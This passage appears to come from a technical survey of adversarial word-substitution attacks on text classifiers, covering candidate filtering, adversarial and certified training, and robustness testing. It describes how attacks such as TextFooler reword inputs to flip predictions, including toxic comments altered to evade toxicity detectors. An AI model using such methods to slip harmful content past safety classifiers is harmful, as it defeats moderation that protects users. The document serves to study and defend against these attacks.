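A judge can also skip the comparison and label the reworded text directly. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model's labels matched the human labels for 86.4% of 7,838 texts. A filter keeps only the texts to which the judge gives the original label, so the share of wrong labels among them could differ from 13.6%. The filter would still let some errors through and discard some good examples.

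### Human review

A person can repair a candidate as well as reject it. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (Laughlin, Collins and colleagues, 2019) presents a dashboard for making these repairs. After a genetic attack runs, the dashboard highlights doubtful replacements and charts nearby words in the embedding space as alternatives. The user can pick one of these or type a new word, then see whether the classifier still makes the mistake. For example, someone could change "grates" back to "grating" and keep the rest of the attack if it still worked.

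Human ratings are noisy and expensive. When Morris and colleagues collected ten ratings per example on a five-point scale, typically only about five raters chose the most common answer. They paid six cents per rating, so at that rate ten ratings for each of 10,000 candidates would cost $6,000. For large collections, it is more practical to have people rate a sample and use those ratings to adjust the automatic filters.

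### Tightening TextFooler's filters

Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average rating was 3.28, close to "not sure". The genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues proposed 4, or "agree", as the minimum for a valid attack.

They then built TFAdjusted, which combines TextFooler's search with the strict constraints from their comparison of search methods: a minimum word similarity of 0.90, a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98, and no new errors according to LanguageTool. The sentence similarity threshold is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878 because it applies to a different encoder, built from BERT.

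| Dataset | Rating, TextFooler | Rating, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Raters judging whether a film-review sentence was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler and 58.8% with TFAdjusted, where guessing would give 50%.

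Most of TextFooler's success on these datasets therefore depended on changes that the stricter filters reject. Some of those changes were reasonable. For example, TextFooler flipped the classifier's prediction on one negative review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept, but TFAdjusted found no way to flip it. The 13.9% for IMDB excludes some good rewordings like this one and probably includes some bad ones, since many individual rewordings could be poor even with an average rating of 4.06.

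To find out which filter mattered most, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time. The table shows the attack's success rates.

| Filters | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences | Inference (MNLI) | Inference (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| Without grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 15.4% | 9.0% |
| Without sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 44.4% | 31.2% |
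| Without word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 82.7% | 69.8% |

Word similarity has by far the largest effect, probably because it limits the substitutes available at every position, while a single bad word hardly changes a sentence encoder's output. The grammar checker adds little once the other two filters are in place. These figures measure how many attacks each filter stops, but not how many of those attacks were invalid. Morris and colleagues report no human ratings for the versions with a filter removed, so the word similarity filter could be stopping many good rewordings.

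### Why strict thresholds leave wrong word forms

Chiang and Lee noticed that TFAdjusted often just replaced a word with another form of the same word. In one news text, "Recall Vote" became "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" became "world oil marketed".

In tests, a word's inflections tended to have embeddings closer to its own than its true synonyms did, and they changed the sentence embedding least. Raising the similarity thresholds therefore excludes synonyms first and leaves the inflections. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, is supposed to remove the ungrammatical ones, but it misses most wrong verb forms. As a result, TFAdjusted exploits weaknesses in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

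This is consistent with the higher human ratings, because Morris and colleagues asked raters about meaning, and a reader can still tell what "world oil marketed" is supposed to mean. They also report that TFAdjusted added no grammatical errors, but they used LanguageTool both to filter candidates and to count errors, so it could hardly have found any.

Chiang and Lee suggest choosing WordNet synonyms by word sense and using encoders more sensitive to small changes in meaning. They also recommend testing the filters on abnormal sentences, since attacks produce many sentences unlike those the filters were built for.

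### Filtering 940,000 attacks on toxicity detectors

In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) filtered attacks on a much larger scale. They ran 25 versions of known attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and A2T, on toxic comments and tweets to make toxicity detectors classify them as harmless. A valid example had to remain toxic, have few grammatical errors and look like something a person might write. Changing "imbecile" to "knucklehead" was valid, but changing "incompetent idiots running Seattle" to "capable geeks running Seattle" was not, because it removed the insult.

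Zhu and colleagues removed duplicates, then used LanguageTool to check grammar and a trained classifier to check naturalness. They kept a text only if two models both classified it as toxic. One was Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose language model given five examples, which was right 76% of the time. The other was a smaller classifier that they had trained on about 2,600 human-labelled attacks, which raised its F1 score from 71% to 94%. After each step, three people judged each of 200 randomly chosen texts, and a fourth settled any disagreement.

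| After this step | Texts left | Still toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Grammar check | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Naturalness classifier | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Toxicity check | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

With 200 texts per step, differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. The grammar check removed about 50,000 texts with no visible gain in either column. The toxicity check roughly halved the share of texts with the wrong label, from 12% to 6%. But if the sample percentages hold for the whole collection, it discarded about 104,000 texts that were still toxic to remove about 33,000 that no longer were.

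Zhu and colleagues then retrained two detectors, DistilBERT and detoxify, on either filtered examples or the same number of unfiltered ones. The table shows the error rates on separate sets of filtered attacks. The harmless texts come from attacks that alter innocent comments until a detector flags them.

| Added to the training data | DistilBERT: toxic texts missed | DistilBERT: harmless texts flagged | detoxify: toxic texts missed | detoxify: harmless texts flagged |
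|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 56.4% | 54.3% | 1.6% |
| Unfiltered attacks | 16.6% | 76.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% |
| Filtered attacks | 14.6% | 75.1% | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| Filtered attacks, balanced with harmless ones | 16.3% | 53.0% | 22.9% | 4.0% |

Retraining greatly reduced the number of toxic texts the models missed, but filtering the attacks first helped DistilBERT by only two percentage points and didn't help detoxify. This may be partly because nearly 89% of the unfiltered attacks were still toxic, so their labels were only moderately noisy. Morris and colleagues also found no significant difference in robustness between models retrained on TextFooler's examples and models retrained on TFAdjusted's.

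After training on toxic attacks alone, both detectors also flagged more of the altered harmless texts as toxic, by about 20 percentage points. Part of their apparent improvement therefore probably came from treating altered text in general as toxic. Adding an equal number of harmless attacks removed most of the increase in flagged harmless texts for detoxify and all of it for DistilBERT, with little loss on the toxic texts. For these two detectors, the balance of labels in the added data mattered more than the filtering.

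### Setting thresholds on a human-rated sample

A threshold from someone else's study may not suit a different encoder, task or length of text. A developer can set a new one as follows:

1. Run the attack with loose filters and draw a similar number of candidates from each range of similarity scores. A sample from a strict attack contains too few bad rewordings to show where they begin. Morris and colleagues tried five minimum sentence similarities, from 0.95 to 0.99, with 100 examples at each and ten ratings per example.
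2. Show the original and the rewording side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted. Ask how far the rater agrees with a statement like the one Morris and colleagues used: "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning."
3. Ask about the label separately. Show another group of raters only the reworded text and have them label it. If grammar matters, ask whether the changes added any errors.
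4. Include some pairs with obvious answers and discard the ratings of people who get them wrong.
5. Choose the lowest threshold at which enough of the accepted candidates are valid, then check it on a fresh sample.

The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. Morris and colleagues warn against a ready-made survey form whose answers run from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", because it inflates the scores of attacks that change only a few words. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the reworded instructions had an average sentence similarity of 0.93, but the researchers still asked people whether the versions set the same task. The choice of raters matters too, especially for slang. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recruited only native speakers and people with the highest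 certified level of English, and gave them a four-point scale with no neutral option.

An average rating is a poor basis for the final choice. If 80% of the examples score 4.5 and the other 20% score 2.3, the average is 4.06, which passes the minimum of 4 even though one example in five is bad. It is better to count the valid examples directly. In this invented case, raters have judged 500 candidates and found 300 of them valid:

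| Minimum similarity | Candidates accepted | Valid among them | Share valid | Share of all valid candidates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 350 | 280 | 80% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 220 | 198 | 90% | 66% |
| 0.98 | 100 | 96 | 96% | 32% |

A developer who can tolerate 10% bad examples would choose a threshold of 0.95. Raising it to 0.98 would cut the bad examples to 4% but lose more than half of the good ones that 0.95 keeps. Reading the examples that pass each threshold would also show whether they are mostly changes of inflection.

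The same sample can show whether a language model is good enough to replace the human raters. Klein found that gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of crowd workers on 92% of pairs, about as often as a single worker did (90–91%). *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) provides a statistical test for this decision. If a model is used, it should rate only the finished candidates and play no part in the search. Otherwise the attack may exploit its mistakes, as may have happened with Yu and colleagues' paraphrases.

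## Adding the examples to the training data

A rewording that passes the filters keeps the label of its seed example, so a developer can train on it like any other labelled text. The developer still has to decide when to generate the rewordings and how much weight to give them.

### Generating once or repeatedly

The simplest procedure is to attack the trained model once, add the rewordings that pass filtering to the training data, and train again. This takes only one search, and people can check the examples before training starts. The alternative is to keep attacking the model as it changes and train on fresh rewordings each time.

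A fixed set of adversarial examples becomes less useful during training because the examples target the weaknesses the model had when they were made. Suppose a classifier mislabels a review when "engineered situations" replaces "contrived situations". After some training on that rewording, it gives the correct label a probability of 99%, so further training on the example barely changes the model. A new attack might now find another word substitution that changes the prediction, but the fixed set wouldn't include it.

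Making more examples at the start helps only up to a point. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added between one and four adversarial versions of each sentence to a film-review training set. BERT generally became more robust as the set grew, but the improvement levelled off at around four to five times the original size. Longer texts have far too many variants to cover this way. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated that a typical IMDB review had about 10³¹ variants under their list of allowed substitutes. Adding up to 64 random variants per review made their models only somewhat more robust.

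Generating examples repeatedly requires a new search each time, so developers tend to choose a fast attack, which may miss weaknesses that a slower one would find. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work on character changes, in which models trained against a fast attack still failed against a search that used more computation.

### The training objective

Yoo and Qi write the goal of adversarial training as

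minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + α · L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ].

- θ stands for all the numbers inside the model that training can adjust.
- x is a training text, y is its label, and E is the average over the training data.
- L is the loss, which for a classifier is usually −ln of the probability it gives to the label y.
- A(θ, x, y) is the rewording that the attack produces from x. It depends on θ because the attack searches for the current model's mistakes. With one-off generation, the old model's numbers stay in this position throughout.
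- α sets how much the loss on the rewording counts. With α = 0, this is ordinary training.

For example, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.4 on the rewording, the two losses are 0.11 and 0.92. With α = 1, the rewording contributes about 90% of the total loss, so it has most of the influence on how the model changes.

The same y appears in both terms. The formula takes for granted that the rewording has not changed the correct answer.

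### The A2T schedule

In image recognition, developers often generate new adversarial examples for every small batch of training data. This is hard to do with text, because many attacks run other neural networks to suggest words or check similarity. Google's sentence encoder alone can take up 9 GB of a graphics processor's memory, which leaves too little room to train a model on the same processor. Yoo and Qi therefore generate the examples between epochs (full passes through the training data):

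1. Train the model for one ordinary epoch, so that it has correct answers to flip.
2. Shuffle the training set and attack one example after another until the number of rewordings reaches 20% of the size of the set. Skip the examples on which the attack fails.
3. Train for one epoch on the original examples and the new rewordings together, with α = 1.
4. Discard the rewordings and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model, for three adversarial epochs in total.

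Their IMDB training set had 20,000 reviews, so the target is 4,000 rewordings per round, or 12,000 over three rounds. Training processes 20,000 + 3 × 24,000 = 92,000 texts, only 15% more than four ordinary epochs. The search for rewordings takes most of the extra time. The A2T attack succeeded on 42.9% of test reviews against an ordinary BERT classifier. At that rate, collecting 4,000 rewordings in the first round would require attacking about 9,300 reviews. This would take more than 15 hours at the speed given earlier, although several processors can share the work.

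The figure of 12,000 is a maximum, because later rounds may fall short of 4,000. The search ends when it has gone through the whole training set, so it can't reach the target if fewer than 20% of attacks succeed. Against the finished model, the success rate on test reviews was 12.7%, which would yield about 2,500 rewordings from 20,000 reviews.

The schedule also gives rewordings less weight than the formula implies, because the formula pairs every original with a rewording, while rewordings make up at most a sixth of the texts in an adversarial epoch. Adding more would not necessarily help. When Yoo and Qi varied the target from 0 to 100% of the training set, the classifier was most robust at 20%, though the exact choice made little difference. They did not try other values of α.

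### Applying rules to the whole training set

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the expert-approved rules to the whole training set instead of searching for an adversarial rewording of each sentence, then retrained on the original and altered sentences together. The rule (color → colour) changes every training question that contains "color", including those the model answers correctly with either spelling. The new training data therefore uses the two spellings interchangeably in many contexts, not just in the few where the change caused an error.

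Applying a rule takes almost no computation, and the altered sentences don't depend on the current model. But the search selected rules that fooled the old model, so finding out whether the retrained model has new weaknesses takes a new search.

Where a rule changes the meaning of a sentence, the altered version goes into the training data too, sometimes with the wrong label.

### Asking for equal outputs

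Training on a rewording with its original label treats it as a separate example. A paired loss instead compares the model's outputs on the two versions and penalises any difference:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(p(x), p(x′)).

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the lists are identical. If the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for a review and 0.6 for its rewording, the predicted label is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23, so training still pushes the two outputs closer. Logit pairing is a variant that compares the model's raw scores before it turns them into probabilities. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025)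 describes a defence that combines logit pairing with adversarial training.

The second term doesn't use the label, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled text. But without the label, it can't penalize a model for giving the same wrong answer to both versions, so it can't replace the first term. It also assumes that the two versions should have the same answer. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, warn that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs, though they offer this as a general consideration, not an experimental result.

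### What wrong labels teach

In the TCAB example, an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" and made a negative review positive. If the developer adds the new text with its old label, the model learns that "enthusiastic" is a sign of a negative review.

Such examples can influence training more than valid ones. A good classifier might give "negative" a probability of only 0.05 for the enthusiastic review, which makes the loss on the old label 3.0. A valid rewording that has just flipped the prediction might still have a probability of 0.45 for the correct label, with a loss of 0.8. The review therefore has a stronger effect on the model's training, even though the model classified it correctly.

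Adding 4,000 rewordings to 20,000 correctly labelled reviews would leave about 8% of the combined set with the wrong label if only half of the rewordings kept the right one, as with TCAB's sentiment texts. A2T's filters are stricter than those of many attacks in TCAB, so the percentage is probably lower for A2T.

Generating new examples after each round of training could make mislabelling worse. Suppose an attack on 100 reviews flips the model's prediction on 40 of them, but 10 of those flips happen because the rewording changed the review's meaning, so the original label no longer fits. A quarter of the new examples are then mislabelled. If training removes 20 of the 30 valid flips and the model still classifies the 10 changed reviews correctly, half of the next batch will be mislabelled. If the model instead learns the wrong labels, the attack's success rate will fall and the model will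 look more robust than it is.

Yoo and Qi suspect that something like this happened with A2T-MLM, a version of their attack that replaces words with a masked language model's suggestions, which can change the meaning. Training on A2T-MLM's examples lowered ordinary accuracy in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On one natural language inference dataset, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.9%, compared with 90.2% after training with the standard A2T attack. Yoo and Qi did not measure how many labels were wrong, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

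This could also explain why RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, seemed more vulnerable to A2T-MLM. The attack succeeded on 81.5% of IMDB reviews against RoBERTa and 76.6% against BERT. RoBERTa may have been better at changing its prediction when a substitute changed the correct answer, and the attack would count that as a success.

A developer who finds a mislabelled rewording can correct the label instead of discarding the text. Training on the enthusiastic review with the label "positive" gives the model an example of a one-word change that should alter its prediction.

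### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Some methods avoid the difficulty of writing valid rewordings by generating no text at all. A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into an embedding before processing it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add a small change δ to these embeddings and train the model to keep its answer:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ].

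X is the sentence's embeddings, f is the model and ε limits the size of the change. The inner maximization searches for the change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the model to reduce the loss under that change.

Because embeddings are continuous, the gradient gives the direction in which to change them to increase the loss. FreeLB starts from a small random δ and takes K steps in that direction, shrinking δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Each step also yields the gradient for θ with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the model once, after the last step. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the model after every step, so it has the same staleness problem on a much shorter timescale, because it always computes δ for a slightly older version of the model.

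Zhu, Cheng and colleagues argue that their adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text, since it can change embeddings in ways that no real word would. This holds only if the limit on those changes, ε, is loose enough to include actual word substitutions. Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" may move the embedding further than ε allows, in which case FreeLB never trains on anything like it.

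The method therefore gives no guarantee about rewordings. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted to improve ordinary accuracy, and they raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared FreeLB with projected gradient descent (PGD), the older method it builds on, and with two later methods, InfoBERT and TAVAT. The table gives results for BERT on film-review sentences, but the training times come from a task with longer texts.

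| Method | Training time | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| PGD | 3.3× | 91.2% | 12.6% |
| FreeLB | 2.6× | 92.2% | 10.8% |
| InfoBERT | 3.8× | 91.9% | 8.3% |
| TAVAT | 1.6× | 90.5% | 12.2% |
| PuRe | 1.2× | 90.9% | 30.4% |

PuRe, their own method, uses no adversarial examples and instead removes the strongest direction shared by the embeddings within each sentence. The four methods that perturb embeddings protected BERT only slightly against actual word substitutions, even allowing for TextFooler's loose constraints.

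Training time has also been a reason to drop FreeLB in recent work. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a formal logic contest. With a smaller model, a configuration using FreeLB and one using a KL consistency loss both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger model, because the consistency loss gave the same benefit without multiplying the training time. The comparison rests on one pair of scores, and the two configurations also differed in another loss term.

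### Training on bounds over all substitutions

Certified training covers every combination of allowed substitutions without generating any of them. Two 2019 papers brought it to text classification, one by Jia and colleagues and the other, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues. Both used interval bound propagation, which replaces each number inside the network with a range that is certain to contain it.

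Suppose "good" may become "great" or "nice", each embedding has just two numbers, p and q, and the model predicts "positive" whenever 2p − q is above zero. The values are invented:

| Word | p | q | 2p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| nice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Across the three words, p lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and q between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is therefore at least 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, so none of the words can flip the prediction. The true minimum is 1.0. The bound is lower because it combines the p of "nice" with the q of "great", and no word on the list has both.

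A real network repeats this calculation layer by layer. If a range has centre μ and radius r, a layer that multiplies by weights W and adds b turns them into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r.

At the output, the method takes the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. If the correct label still has the highest score, no combination of allowed substitutions can change the model's answer. Jia and colleagues train on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss in this worst case.

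On IMDB, their best model was guaranteed to classify 74.2% of test reviews correctly under any allowed rewording. Its accuracy under a genetic attack was 75.0%, so the guarantee was nearly as high as it could have been. Checking the guarantee for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. But each training epoch took two to four times as long as usual, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%.

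The guarantee applies only to substitutes on the list, which the developer chooses and an attacker can ignore. It doesn't cover inserted words or restructured sentences. If the list contains a word that changes the meaning, the training also teaches the model to ignore that change. Jia and colleagues allowed each word to change only once, to one of its own neighbours. They had considered giving the same embedding to all words linked by a chain of neighbours, but that would have merged 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

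Huang and colleagues limited each sentence to three changes so that they could test every variant. With keyboard typos, a model trained on adversarial examples had 74.9% accuracy against the attack used in its training, but only 25.8% when they tried all the variants. The certified model kept 73.1%. With synonyms, the two kinds of training were much closer, at 74.6% and 76.5%, and certified training lowered ordinary accuracy from 85.0% to 81.7%. The gap was probably wider for typos because a sentence had up to 1.4 million typo variants but at most 5,136 synonym variants, and a fast attack is more likely to miss a variant that fools the model in the larger set.

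Both studies used small networks, and depth remains the main obstacle. Each layer can widen the ranges, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges became too loose to use with BERT. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all the recent leading methods of certified training are still based on interval bounds.

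Newer work on text tries to improve the guarantees by limiting how sharply a model's output can respond to its input. Bouri and Saoud penalise the largest possible slope of the output and report guarantees for 84.3% of IMDB reviews. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also penalise curvature (how quickly the slope changes) and report 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset. Their bound adds a curvature term to a slope term that is already sufficient alone, so the extra term can only loosen it. Any improvement presumably comes from the penalty's effect on training. They derive the method only for LSTMs and convolutional networks, which are older and much smaller than today's leading language models.

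*CluCERT* (2025) certifies a large language model's answers without retraining the model. Its method, smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and uses the results to work out how many word substitutions the combined answer can withstand. The experiments used 1,000 altered copies per input, so most of the extra computation happens each time someone uses the model.

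## Testing the retrained model against the attack it was trained on

The obvious way to test a retrained model is to run the same attack again and count how many of the model's predictions flip. The model was trained on this attack, so a developer should at least expect fewer flips than before. But some ways of testing make a model look much more robust than it is, and studies that used the same attack on the same data disagree about whether retraining helped.

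### Holding back seed examples

A developer should divide the seed examples before the first attack and keep one part out of the search, the filtering and the training, so that it can be used to test the retrained model. Validation sentences that supplied rewordings for training can't be used for this test, because the model has already seen the correct label for a close copy of each one. Splitting the finished rewordings at random leaves the same problem, since two versions of one sentence can land on opposite sides of the split.

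A model can learn its adversarial training examples well and still misclassify many others. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) retrained models until they correctly classified at least 90% of the adversarial texts in their training data. In the comparison that followed, the models correctly classified 51.92% of adversarial texts.

Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, split their test set in half for this reason. They tested models that classify programs, for example by whether a program contains a security flaw. Their attack, CODA, renames variables and replaces structures with equivalent ones, such as one kind of loop with another, without changing what the program does. They added altered programs from one half to the training data and tested the retrained models on altered programs from the other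 half. Across 15 models, retraining fixed an average of 73.95% of the faults that CODA had found in the second half, ranging from 34% to 95%.

Ordinary accuracy stayed within one percentage point after retraining, but Tian and colleagues measured it on the original test set. If they used the whole set, half of its programs had altered copies in the training data, which could have hidden a drop in accuracy.

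Testing a retrained model's robustness requires attacking it, because accuracy on unaltered texts can rise without any change in how the model handles rewordings. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes retraining a news classifier on rewordings of 500 to 2,000 training texts, but treats its higher accuracy on the unaltered test set as evidence of robustness.

### Old flips and new ones

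The altered programs in Tian and colleagues' second half were a fixed adversarial test set, because CODA had made them to fool the old models. By construction, the old model scores 0% on a set of inputs that flipped its predictions, so any change that retraining makes to those predictions raises the score.

Even a model with no adversarial training can do well on texts altered to fool another model. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter texts until they fooled a BERT classifier, then tested two models with different architectures on them. Those models correctly classified 84% and 85% of the altered IMDB reviews, and 58% and 55% of the altered inference examples. A second ordinary model, trained from a different random starting point, would therefore be a fairer baseline than the attacked model's 0%.

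A renewed attack reruns the search from the start against the retrained model. Yoo and Qi tested their A2T-trained BERT models on fixed sets of 1,000 rewordings that had fooled the ordinary model, and with renewed attacks that started from 1,000 test texts.

| Dataset | Fixed set: ordinary model's accuracy | Fixed set: retrained model's accuracy | Attack success against ordinary model | Renewed attack's success against retrained model |
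|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0% | 94.6% | 42.9% | 12.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 0% | 92.0% | 25.4% | 11.5% |
| Film-review sentences | 0% | 65.9% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| Inference (SNLI) | 0% | 56.4% | 53.3% | 15.6% |

Judged by the fixed set, retraining removed about 95% of the flips on IMDB, but the attack's success rate fell by only 70%. The attack flipped about 429 of 1,000 reviews with the ordinary model. The retrained model would still misclassify about 23 of those rewordings, but the renewed attack flipped 127 reviews. At least about 100 of these flips must therefore come from new rewordings, which the fixed set could not contain. For film-review sentences, retraining removed two thirds of the flips judged by the fixed set, but the success rate fell by only 37%.

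The inference results show the opposite pattern. The fixed-set score of 56.4% is about what Jin and colleagues' unrelated models achieved without adversarial training, though against a different attack. The renewed attack shows a much larger improvement, but may overstate it. Out of 1,000 examples, the old attack flipped about 533, and the retrained model would still get about 232 of those rewordings wrong, yet the renewed attack found only 156 flips. Some of the 232 may not count as flips, because the retrained model may have misclassified the originals too, but the gap suggests that the new search missed some flips. A developer can guard against both problems by running both tests on held-back seeds and counting a failure if either an old or a new rewording flips the answer.

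Yoo and Qi also checked whether extra data of any kind would have helped as much. They trained other models with about as many new texts, but made these without using an attack to select them. Some were translated into German and back, and others came from SSMBA, a method in which a language model fills in masked words. On IMDB, translation lowered A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 33.1% and SSMBA lowered it to 29.5%, so extra data accounts for part of the improvement there. On film-review sentences, translation lowered the rate only from 20.9% to 19.2%, and SSMBA raised it slightly.

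### Retraining on rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their retrained models with the rules the experts had approved. They applied the rules to validation examples that the model classified correctly and counted how many answers changed.

| Task | Flips before | Flips after | Ordinary error before | Ordinary error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions | 12.6% | 1.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% |
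| Film reviews | 12.6% | 3.4% | 22.1% | 21.3% |

They report that ordinary error changed no more than they would expect from retraining with a different random start. Flips fell by much more. They also fell on sentences that weren't in the training data, so the models did more than memorise individual rewordings.

But the same rules produced both the training examples and the test. A model that has learned to treat "colour" like "color" will pass, even if it now fails on some other spelling. Ribeiro and colleagues did not repeat the rule search on the retrained models.

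The search also used the validation data to choose the rules, keeping those that flipped many of the old model's predictions on those sentences. This probably makes the starting figure of 12.6% slightly too high. Applying the rules to a second ordinary model would show how much of the fall came from this selection, though the selection is unlikely to explain most of it.

### Conflicting results from renewed attacks

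Three studies added adversarial examples to the training data once, retrained the model, and found it more robust when they repeated the attack. Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's successful rewordings of the training data to the original set and trained BERT on both. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports a similar experiment with an attack designed to need few queries.

In *AdvExpander*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020) retrained RE2, a model that compares two sentences. The AdvExpander attack inserts phrases instead of replacing words. For example, it expands "most people" to "most people whom I interviewed" in both sentences of a pair. For the AdvExpander result in the table below, they added only 80,000 AdvExpander examples to the training data. For the TextFooler result, they added 80,000 examples from each attack.

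| Study | Model and data | Attack | Accuracy under attack before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | BERT, film-review sentences | TextFooler | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | BERT, inference | TextFooler | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| *BufferSearch* | BERT, film-review sentences | BufferSearch | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Shao and colleagues | RE2, inference | TextFooler | 2.9% | 7.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | RE2, inference | AdvExpander | 23.8% | 30.0% |

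All five figures improved, but the retrained models still failed on most examples. TextFooler's success rate against Shao and colleagues' model fell only from about 97% to 92%. BufferSearch's fell from 96% to 84%.

Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness from adversarial training. They attacked all 9,595 film-review sentences in their training set. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, and its strictly filtered version, TFAdjusted, produced 825. They trained five BERT models on the original data, five on that data plus the TextFooler examples, and five on that data plus the TFAdjusted examples. They then ran both attacks again, starting from 1,000 test sentences. They note that Alzantot and colleagues had also found no effect from adversarial training.

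### Testing the explanations

The disagreement between Jin and colleagues and Morris and colleagues is surprising because both used TextFooler to attack BERT on film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues suggest that luck may explain it. The robustness of their own models varied considerably with the random start and the number of training epochs. Jin and colleagues may have trained just one model on each training set and happened to see an improvement.

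Jin and colleagues' gain of 7.2 percentage points is probably too large to come from the choice of test sentences alone, since the standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 points with 1,000 test sentences. Variation between training runs adds further uncertainty, which can't be measured with a single pair of models. That variation could plausibly explain the gain, but this isn't established, because the retrained model would have had to come out ahead by chance on both of their datasets.

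A shortage of training examples can't explain Morris and colleagues' result with TextFooler, because they added 7,382 examples, equal to 77% of the original training set. A2T's target is 20% in each round. A shortage could explain their result with TFAdjusted, for which they added only 825 examples. TFAdjusted also succeeded on only 10.6% of film-review sentences before retraining. Even if retraining had prevented a quarter of those successful attacks, the success rate would have fallen by less than three percentage points, which is hard to detect when models vary this much.

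Loose filtering doesn't explain the disagreement either, since both studies trained on TextFooler's loosely filtered examples. It may explain why the gains in the table are small. If a prediction flips because a rewording really changed the text's meaning, a model could avoid the flip only by learning to ignore such changes.

The timing of the attacks may matter more. All the studies in this comparison generated their examples once, against the old model, while Yoo and Qi generated new ones before each of three epochs. They also trained three models for each combination of model type, dataset and training method. A2T's success rate fell by 35% to 83% of its original value in all eight combinations of BERT or RoBERTa with a dataset, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But A2T also uses stricter constraints than TextFooler, and Yoo and Qi did not train a model on A2T examples generated only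 once. So we can't tell from their results whether the improvement came from the repeated attacks, the better examples or both.

Retraining also made an attack with weaker filters much less successful. When Yoo and Qi trained on examples from A2T-MLM, the version of their attack that uses a masked language model, its success rate on IMDB fell from 76.6% to 48.3% against BERT and from 81.5% to 37.0% against RoBERTa. A2T-MLM often changes the meaning of a text, so part of this fall could come from the models learning wrong labels.

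### Attacks that stop too early

A weak search can make any model look robust because it misses weaknesses that a better search would find. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler choose words at random, an unchanged BERT classifier's accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% to 80.8% on news texts and from 4.0% to 59.2% on inference.

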